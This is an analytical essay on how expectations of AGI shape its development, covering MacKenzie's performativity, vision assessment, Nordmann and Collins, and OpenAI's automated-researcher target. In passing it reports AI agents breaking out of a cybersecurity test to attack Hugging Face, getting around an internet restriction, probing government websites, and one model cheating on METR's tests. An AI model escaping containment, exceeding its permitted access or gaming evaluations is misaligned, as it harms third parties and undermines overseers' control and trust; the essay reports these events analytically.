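Donald MacKenzie's *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) examines how economists' theories change financial markets, which he calls performativity. He distinguishes weaker and stronger forms. In the weakest, traders use a theory without it changing what they do. In a stronger form, using the theory affects the market. In the strongest, using it makes the market behave more as the theory describes. MacKenzie calls this "Barnesian" performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who had written about beliefs that validate themselves, such as the belief that someone is a leader, which is true if other people treat her as one.

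MacKenzie's main case is a formula for pricing options, contracts that give someone the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published the theory in 1973, the year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago. MacKenzie compared prices before and after traders adopted the formula to find out whether their use of it brought prices closer to those it predicted. He warns that such a shift is consistent with Barnesian performativity but doesn't prove it, because something else might have moved the prices. He concludes that using the formula did have this effect for a time, but no longer does.

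People can also make a theory less true by using it, which MacKenzie calls counterperformativity. In the 1980s many American fund managers bought "portfolio insurance", which used option theory to limit their losses by selling as the market fell. The theory assumed that prices would move fairly smoothly and that the seller's own trades wouldn't affect them. But when many funds sold at once, they pushed prices down further, which required them to sell more. MacKenzie (2006) treats the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day, as a possible case of counterperformativity.

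*Pomo Periscope VI* (2006), a post on the academic blog Organizations and Markets, objects that this is too convenient. If a theory comes true, sociologists can say that people made it true by using it, and if it fails, they can call it counterperformative. The objection would be fair if they used the word for every failure, but MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, reserve it for cases in which using a model actively undermines what the model assumes. Anyone who uses the word therefore has to show how that happened. For the 1987 crash, a researcher could look for the funds' sales in the trading records, and someone who said that forecasts of AGI were undermining themselves would need comparable evidence.

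The philosopher Uskali Mäki argues in *Performativity* that the term "performativity" blurs two relationships, causing something and constituting it. A spark causes a fire, whereas saying "I do" at a wedding, in the right circumstances, constitutes getting married. Both relationships occur in AI. Under the profit test in Microsoft and OpenAI's leaked agreement, a system that earned enough would count as AGI, however limited it was. Agreeing on a definition can make a system AGI in this sense overnight, but somebody still has to do the engineering to give a model a better memory.

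MacKenzie also argues that a researcher who wants to know whether traders have made a formula truer has to study prices as well as traders. He admits that his own field, the sociology of scientific knowledge, has sometimes been reluctant to study the things that scientists study. Likewise, an STS scholar who claims that expectations are helping to bring AGI about has to find out whether AI systems are getting closer to it.

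He also notes that a theory is more durable once people have built it into procedures and equipment, since it can then affect people who doubt it or have never heard of it. The expectation of AGI is already built into long-term contracts for chips and electricity. If investors lost confidence tomorrow, many half-finished data centres would probably still open, and the slowdown would come later and more gradually than the earlier calculation suggests.

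### What belief cannot do

An engineer might object that belief can't make an unworkable method work. Organizations and Markets argues that theories change reality only within real limits, and MacKenzie agrees. He imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave double the correct price, and that everyone had adopted it. Buyers would have steadily lost money, other traders would have exploited the error, and the formula would soon have fallen out of use.

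Moore's law had similar limits. The chipmakers' target worked because transistors could still get much smaller, and a roadmap couldn't have made that possible. If aircraft makers in 1965 had agreed to double the speed of airliners every two years, and their suppliers had planned accordingly, airliners would have had to go from about 900 kilometres an hour to 28,800 by 1975, which is fast enough to go into orbit.

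The engineer's objection refutes the claim that AGI will arrive because enough people believe in it. It is consistent with the more modest claim that expectations affect how quickly people explore what is possible and which possibilities they explore first. For example, a method that could produce AGI won't do so if nobody pays to develop it.

Expectations could even delay AGI by affecting which methods people explore. If language models can't reach AGI and a different method is needed, gifted researchers who join language-model companies because they expect AGI soon leave fewer people to look for that method. But a company with hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to try several approaches, and may switch if the first one stalls. Which effect is larger depends on how companies respond to disappointing results, which STS scholars are well placed to study.

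The chance that AGI is built depends on both funding and whether the technical methods can work. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that methods within reach of today's companies can produce AGI. Suppose also that, if they can, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% if funding continues and 30% if it collapses. The overall chance is then 30% with continued funding and 15% without it. If the methods have only a 10% chance of working, these figures fall to 6% and 3%. Continued funding doubles the chance of AGI in both cases, but information about funding alone can't establish whether that chance is high or low.

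### When fear slows the work

Belief that AGI is close can also slow its development, if people are frightened and act on their fear. Merton wrote in 1936 about prophecies that lead people to prevent what they predict, and Biggs calls such prophecies "suicidal". People may even use a prediction deliberately to prevent what it describes. MacKenzie and Bamford describe a family of financial models, advocated by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, that practitioners adopted to make the world the models described less likely. A government could use an alarming forecast of AGI in the same way.

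AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had got around an internet restriction on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it with earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

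These pauses are weaker evidence for the power of the AGI imaginary than they may seem. OpenAI was responding to its agents' actions, and a company that had never mentioned AGI might also stop training a system that had attacked another firm. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, is better evidence. He argued that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

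Other powerful people opposed slowing down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Competition has also weakened the companies' own promises. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

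Fear of AGI can slow its development or speed it up. Someone who thinks AGI will be dangerous may want everyone to slow down, or may want a company or country she trusts to build it first. Knowing that she is afraid isn't enough to predict which she will choose. An analyst also has to look at what she thinks her rivals will do.

The length of a pause also matters less than whether it changes the rate of growth afterwards. In the earlier calculation, stopping all work for two weeks would delay the millionfold increase by two weeks, or perhaps less, because companies would keep installing chips. Cutting the growth of training compute from 5-fold to 1.5-fold would delay it by at least four years. To have a comparable effect, a government would have to limit how much computing power companies could add each year, or the companies would have to agree on a limit. Neither the August pauses nor the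 September accord set such a limit.

A successful slowdown would make the original forecasts harder to judge. If AGI failed to arrive by 2028 because governments had taken the forecast seriously and limited training, the date would have been wrong, but the forecaster might have been right about what would have happened without the limits. She would have to show that the limits were large enough to account for the delay. The August pauses lasted for weeks, so they could explain a delay of a few weeks but not one of years.

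## Ways to study a vision and judge its plausibility together

Some scholars who study visions of new technology also ask whether the technology will work. Many of them started with nanotechnology, the making of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre. In the 2000s governments paid philosophers and social scientists to assess it when most of its promised products didn't exist yet. Several concluded that they couldn't give useful advice about a promise without asking how believable it was.

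### Three claims in one promise

In *Assessing Expectations*, Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011) find three claims in a typical promise about a technology: that it will work (feasibility), that people will use it as its makers intend (usability), and that it will meet a real need (desirability). Each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

Their main example is a chip that the University of Twente announced in 2010, which would let a man test his fertility at home. The chip can count sperm cells because each one changes the electrical resistance between two electrodes as it flows past them.

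To assess feasibility, the analyst finds out who is making the claim, to whom and why. She then visits the laboratory, where researchers discuss their difficulties more openly than in press releases. The developers of a sperm-testing chip, for example, had shown that it could tell sperm from tiny balls, but they didn't yet know whether it could measure how well the sperm swam. They also didn't expect it to be accurate enough to replace the decisive laboratory tests.

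To judge usability, she writes out everything that would have to happen, such as how the man gets the chip, how often he repeats the test and what his gynaecologist does with the result. She shows this account to gynaecologists, nurses and patients, who may spot a step that wouldn't work or think of uses the engineers hadn't considered, such as testing a bull before selling it.

Whether a technology seems desirable depends on who is asked. Engineers might care most about accuracy, doctors about keeping control of the results, and patients about convenience. Lucivero and colleagues think promoters tend to overestimate what is feasible and wrongly assume that people will keep valuing what they value now. The contraceptive pill, for example, separated sex from having children, which weakened one of the main arguments against homosexuality.

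The method counts a claim as plausible if a particular audience finds it credible. This is a weakness, because investors, for example, can find a false claim credible. Lucivero and colleagues therefore recommend consulting more kinds of people and comparing the promise with the history of similar ones. This helps to catch mistakes that one group would miss, but agreement among engineers, nurses and patients still doesn't show how probable the claim is.

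The laboratory visit is also harder to arrange for AGI than for a fertility chip, because AI companies control who sees their unreleased models. Specialists also aren't always frank in private. The AI researchers Galanos interviewed worried that hype would harm their work by raising hopes and fears they couldn't live up to. That worry gives a researcher a reason to play down what AI can do, even one who exaggerates it in funding applications.

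### Vision assessment and the place of feasibility

Technology assessment is research that advises parliaments and the public on the likely effects of new technologies. In *Vision Assessment* (2000), John Grin and Armin Grunwald extended this research to the visions that guide engineers and funders, arguing that people who want to influence how a technology develops have to examine these visions critically.

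Karafyllis (2009), in *Facts or Fiction*, describes four steps in the version that Grunwald and his colleagues in Karlsruhe developed. The assessor collects the visions in the current debate about a technology, analyses their content and strategic role, evaluates the values they imply, and examines their practical effects on society. She objects that an assessor could take all four steps and judge whether a future is desirable without finding out whether the technology can work. She also points out that the method relies on interviews with scientists and on media reports, although scientists and journalists both have an interest in promoting their work.

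Ferrari, Coenen and Grunwald (2012), in *Visions and Ethics in Current Discourse on Human Enhancement*, give feasibility a clearer role in assessing visions of the future. An assessor needs technical data about existing prototypes and has to explore possible breakthroughs. The assessor then separates a vision into established knowledge, uncertainties, convenient assumptions and values, judges each element, and compares the whole vision with rival ones.

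Suppose an executive promises that AGI will arrive by 2028 and defeat most diseases within ten years. The promise makes assumptions about both AI progress and how quickly doctors can test new treatments. If AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2028, and the medical part had a 20% chance given that it did, the whole promise would have only a 6% chance of coming true. Someone who judged the promise as a single vision could easily miss how unlikely it is.

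Ferrari and colleagues also want the advice to reflect how good the available knowledge is. Regulators can address now whether manufacturers may put nanoparticles in food, because the effects are measurable. Early thinking about much more speculative technologies can clarify concepts and values, but it is a poor basis for regulation.

Assessments of feasibility can influence what people attempt. Beck and colleagues describe how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change selected pathways that fitted the temperature targets governments had agreed, which narrowed the discussion to a few technical routes to the same endpoint. Beck and colleagues want studies of imaginaries to look beyond technical feasibility, but such studies can still take it into account.

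### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that many ethicists of nanotechnology had skipped the question of feasibility. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes arguments that begin with a doubtful "if" and end with an urgent "then". For example, if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, then machines might read our thoughts, so we need to protect our privacy. Readers end up worrying about mind-reading machines although nobody has shown that they are likely.

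Nordmann argued that debating such futures makes them seem more real. He quotes a Guardian article about memory enhancement and brain implants which said the idea was not at all far-fetched. No brain researchers were consulted on this point, and the article supported it by saying that such scenarios had prompted fierce debate. Karafyllis noticed something similar in her own field, where scholars were publishing so much about nanotechnology, including in a new journal called *NanoEthics*, that the technology seemed to exist already.

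Nordmann also thought that ethical concern was a "scarce and valuable resource". Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* applies this point to molecular nanotechnology, which its supporters expected to bring an age of global abundance. The more time ethicists spend on that prospect, the less they have for technologies already changing people's lives. Nordmann's examples of neglected subjects were new materials and the radio tags that let computers identify objects in a room. Grunwald acknowledged that if the critics were right, large parts of nanoethics were misguided.

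Nordmann's texts show how debate could lend credibility to a speculative future, but he didn't measure whether readers believed in that future more afterward. Researchers could test this by giving one group an ethical discussion of AGI and another group an article on a different subject, then asking both groups when they expect AGI to arrive.

The usual reply is that if independent scholars refuse to assess a speculative future, only its promoters will assess it. A minister deciding whether to build a power station for AI data centres will use the companies' estimate of future demand if nobody else has made one. Ferrari and colleagues add that people who discuss only what is certain to happen lose the chance to influence what happens. They also cite the philosopher Rebecca Roache, who defended speculation by arguing that concentrating on pressing issues can distract people from important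 ones.

This reply leaves out part of Nordmann's 2007 argument, that people should ask how credible a vision is before discussing its consequences. It is a stronger objection to his later proposal for a "forensics of wishing", which Ferrari and colleagues quote. In it, assessors would examine the wishes behind a research programme without estimating how likely it was to succeed. They might learn a lot about why engineers want AGI, but the minister would still have only the companies' figure.

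One of Nordmann's examples now allows a rough check of both a forecast and his doubts about it. Notes from a workshop recorded that brain implants let paralysed people communicate at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later. They included the suggestion that patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020 if progress continued at that rate. Nordmann doubted that there was a trend to extrapolate. In 2023 teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reported in *Nature* that patients with implants had reached 62 and 78 words a minute, around half the speed of ordinary conversation. The extrapolation was too optimistic, but it was a better guide than assuming the technology would remain remote. Nordmann was still right to distinguish these devices from mind-reading, because they detect a patient's attempts to move the muscles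 used in speech.

Nordmann was also suspicious of Nick Bostrom's 2006 claim that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption. He replied that being unable to rule something out isn't enough reason to take it seriously. That logic is sound, but a scholar who followed it in 2007 and ignored human-level AI would have been badly prepared for the arguments governments are having now.

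### Nanotechnology, hydrogen cars and battery cars

Studying a technology's promoters may not be enough to predict whether it will succeed. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), for example, Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines that would build almost anything atom by atom. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that an assembler's "fingers" would be made of atoms too, which would make them too fat and too sticky to place other atoms precisely. Drexler answered that his designs didn't need such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler.

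Drexler's vision helped make nanotechnology exciting, but most government money went to chemists and materials scientists. Smalley had co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes, so he had a reason to keep the field respectable. These facts would help a sociologist explain who got the funding, but they don't show whether an assembler's fingers would be too sticky. The outcome isn't settled yet. Nordmann cites a prediction that molecular manufacturing could arrive within 20 to 50 years, or 2027 at the earliest.

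Hydrogen cars make a better test because they can be compared closely with battery cars. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed spending $1.2 billion on hydrogen-powered cars and said that a child born that year might drive one as a first car. Battery cars had already disappointed people. In the 1990s General Motors had leased out an electric car, the EV1, then taken the cars back and crushed most of them. Many of the same companies and governments had promoted both technologies with similar promises of clean air and less dependence on oil. A sociologist comparing those promises in 2003 might well have thought hydrogen more likely to succeed.

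She would have lost. The International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million sales of electric cars in 2024, including plug-in hybrids, while sales of hydrogen cars were in the thousands. An engineer could have given her one reason to expect this. Making hydrogen from electricity keeps about 70% of the energy, compressing and transporting it keeps about 85% of the rest, and a fuel cell turns about 55% of what remains back into electricity. The result is

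0.70 × 0.85 × 0.55 ≈ 0.33

so the car gets about a third of the original energy, whereas a battery car can use roughly three-quarters.

Petrol cars waste most of their energy too, so efficiency alone didn't decide the outcome. Battery prices also fell by about 90% after 2010, which few people had predicted. The usability questions that Lucivero and colleagues recommend would have helped here. Hydrogen drivers need a network of special filling stations, which companies don't want to build until there are drivers, while many battery car owners can charge at home.

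Hydrogen cars and molecular assemblers are poor evidence about how often promised technologies fail, because people choose them as examples after they have disappointed. A list of 20 famous failures leaves out the promises that were kept, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the next one is to fail. Lucivero and colleagues write that expectations usually turn out to be false or incomplete, but almost any forecast is incomplete, and they don't count how many were false.

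Finding a base rate requires choosing the forecasts before knowing how they turned out. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For a 2002 article, Richard Albright had reviewers judge the list, and they thought about 80% of the forecasts about computing and communications had come true, compared with fewer than half in other fields.

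It is unclear which of these rates applies to AGI. AGI is a computing technology, but forecasts of human-level AI have done much worse than forecasts about computers in general. For example, Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A base rate is therefore only a starting point, and assessors also need evidence about the particular technology.

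### Harry Collins and what machines can't learn

Harry Collins, who identified the experimenter's regress, helped found the symmetrical study of science. But when he writes about AI, he uses a sociological theory to predict what machines can do, instead of setting that question aside.

Collins thinks people learn a language by taking part in the society that speaks it. A phrase's meaning depends on the situation and keeps changing, so nobody could write down everything a speaker knows. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he concluded that no computer would be fluent in a natural language, pass a severe Turing test or have full human-like intelligence unless it was fully embedded in human society. He added that gradual improvements to the techniques of the time wouldn't achieve this embedding.

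As a severe test, he proposed having a computer edit a passage full of errors, some of them deliberate, as when a writer announces that she is about to misspell a word. A human editor would leave that mistake alone, while a simple spell-checker would correct it.

Unlike some critics of AI, Collins puts little weight on computers' lack of bodies. He spent decades talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing their experiments or mathematics. In 2006, nine of these physicists compared his written answers to seven technical questions with those of another gravitational-wave physicist. Seven of the nine couldn't tell which answers were the physicist's, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. He takes this as evidence that someone can come to understand a practice deeply through conversation alone. If so, he can less easily dismiss a system that learns only from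 language.

His 2018 prediction now looks wrong if "fluent" has its ordinary meaning. Large language models can edit a text, continue a joke and explain why an error was deliberate. Vid Kocijan and colleagues wrote in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that by 2019 AI systems had scored over 90% on a test of understanding from context. Systems taking the test must work out, for instance, what "it" refers to when a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations is also evidence against the prediction. These models developed from the neural networks of the 2010s, so Collins can't easily say that they use a completely new technique.

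He could answer that none of these tests was severe enough. That may be true of five minutes of small talk, but if he calls a test too easy only after a computer has passed it, no result can ever count against his prediction. He could also say that reading billions of sentences written by people is a way of being embedded in society. His claim that fluency requires socialisation could then still be true, but he would still have been wrong about what the techniques of 2018 could lead to.

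Collins conceded some of this in 2024. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, he acknowledged startling improvements in how computers handle language. But he argued that learning from the internet is still different from socialisation, because the models have nothing like the childhood in which people acquire moral understanding. In his view, this is why they give false answers as fluently as true ones, and companies try to socialise them afterwards. He allowed that later models might acquire something equivalent to a childhood.

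The new claim fits some of the evidence from 2026. Models still make things up, and Sol's cheating on METR's tests suggests that it hadn't absorbed the norms human programmers are expected to follow. But people who had ordinary childhoods also lie and cheat, so we can't conclude that the lack of a childhood caused these failures. Collins would have better evidence if models that spent months working with the same people became more honest than equally capable models that had only read about work. If companies instead fixed these failures with more of the training they already use, his explanation would look much weaker.

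His record shows that the sociology of knowledge can produce predictions about AI that other people can check, though these predictions, like anyone's, can be wrong.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might totally fail to meet these goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the automated researcher as a system that could deliver larger research projects on its own.

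An assessor first has to make this precise, because "larger" could mean a week or a year. Under one possible definition, by the end of March 2028 outsiders choose 20 open questions about AI that would each take a skilled researcher about three months. The system receives the questions and a computing budget but no further human help. Specialists then read its papers and papers by human researchers, without knowing which are which, and accept the system's at least as often as the humans'. The system doesn't have to decide which questions matter, which is harder.

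Several groups gain if people believe in the target. OpenAI has been seeking investment, many of its employees own shares, and chipmakers sell it hardware. Campaigners who want strict laws soon can use the date to argue that time is short. Critics who have called the industry's promises empty would enjoy seeing OpenAI miss the target. OpenAI had good reasons to announce an ambitious target whether or not it was realistic, so the announcement's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the other evidence matters much more.

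On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Meeting the goal on schedule counts in OpenAI's favour, but the company chose the goal, made the measurements and announced the result. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. If the agents succeeded in 40% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 20% without help.

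Anthropic's figures show faster growth. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it "led" research, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic had said earlier that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, but writing code is only part of research.

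Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained twofold acceleration. This may seem hard to square with the 26%, but a standard formula from computer science shows that the two are compatible. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If s is 0.26 and Claude does its share instantly, this comes to 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Research would go 35% faster at most, because people would still need as long as before for the other 74%. For research to go twice as fast, AI would have to take over at least half of the work. The formula treats Anthropic's index as a share of working time, which it may not be, and it leaves out any help Claude gives with work that people lead.

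The best independent evidence comes from a small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out much the same.

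This fits the view that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging what a good result would be. But two rejections are weak evidence, because NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions. If the same rate applied here, two human papers would both be rejected about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The judges had also answered the same questions themselves, which made them well informed but perhaps harder to please.

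How fast AI would have to improve to meet the target depends on which test results are used as the starting point. The target of three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. In March 2026, METR's tests gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Going from 16 hours to 500 by March 2028 would take about five doublings, or one every five months, which is slower than the recent trend. But OpenAI's agents succeeded in only 46% of the company's own tasks lasting two to four hours. Going from four hours to 500 would take seven doublings in about 17 months, or one every two and a half months, which is faster than the trend.

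| Starting point | Doublings needed | Time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours on METR's tests, March 2026 | 5 | About 5 months |
| 4 hours on OpenAI's own research tasks, October 2026 | 7 | About 2.5 months |

The second starting point is more relevant because the target concerns actual research, and it makes the target look ambitious. AI could still meet the target if automated research speeds up further progress, as OpenAI hopes, or if the recent doubling in the agents' success rate continues to much longer tasks. But OpenAI seems more likely to miss the date than to meet it under this definition. A looser definition that allowed regular human help would make success considerably more likely.

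The claims about usability and desirability also need checking. Somebody has to review what an automated researcher produces, and after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had good reason not to leave its most capable systems unsupervised. It could therefore build a system able to work alone for three months and decide not to let it do so. Even the people making the promise aren't sure how quickly they want it to come true, since within a week of announcing the intern, Altman agreed with Dario Amodei that the industry needed to pace itself.

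Some results would count against the target well before 2028. If OpenAI's agents are on course, they should succeed about half the time on week-long tasks without help by summer 2027. If people still have to step in during most of the day-long tasks the agents complete by then, the date will look unrealistic. A larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' study would also be informative, especially if reviewers who didn't know who had written each paper still rejected the agents' papers much more often than people's. If OpenAI declares success in March 2028 while its staff are still choosing the methods and restarting failed projects, it will have built a better research assistant but missed the target.
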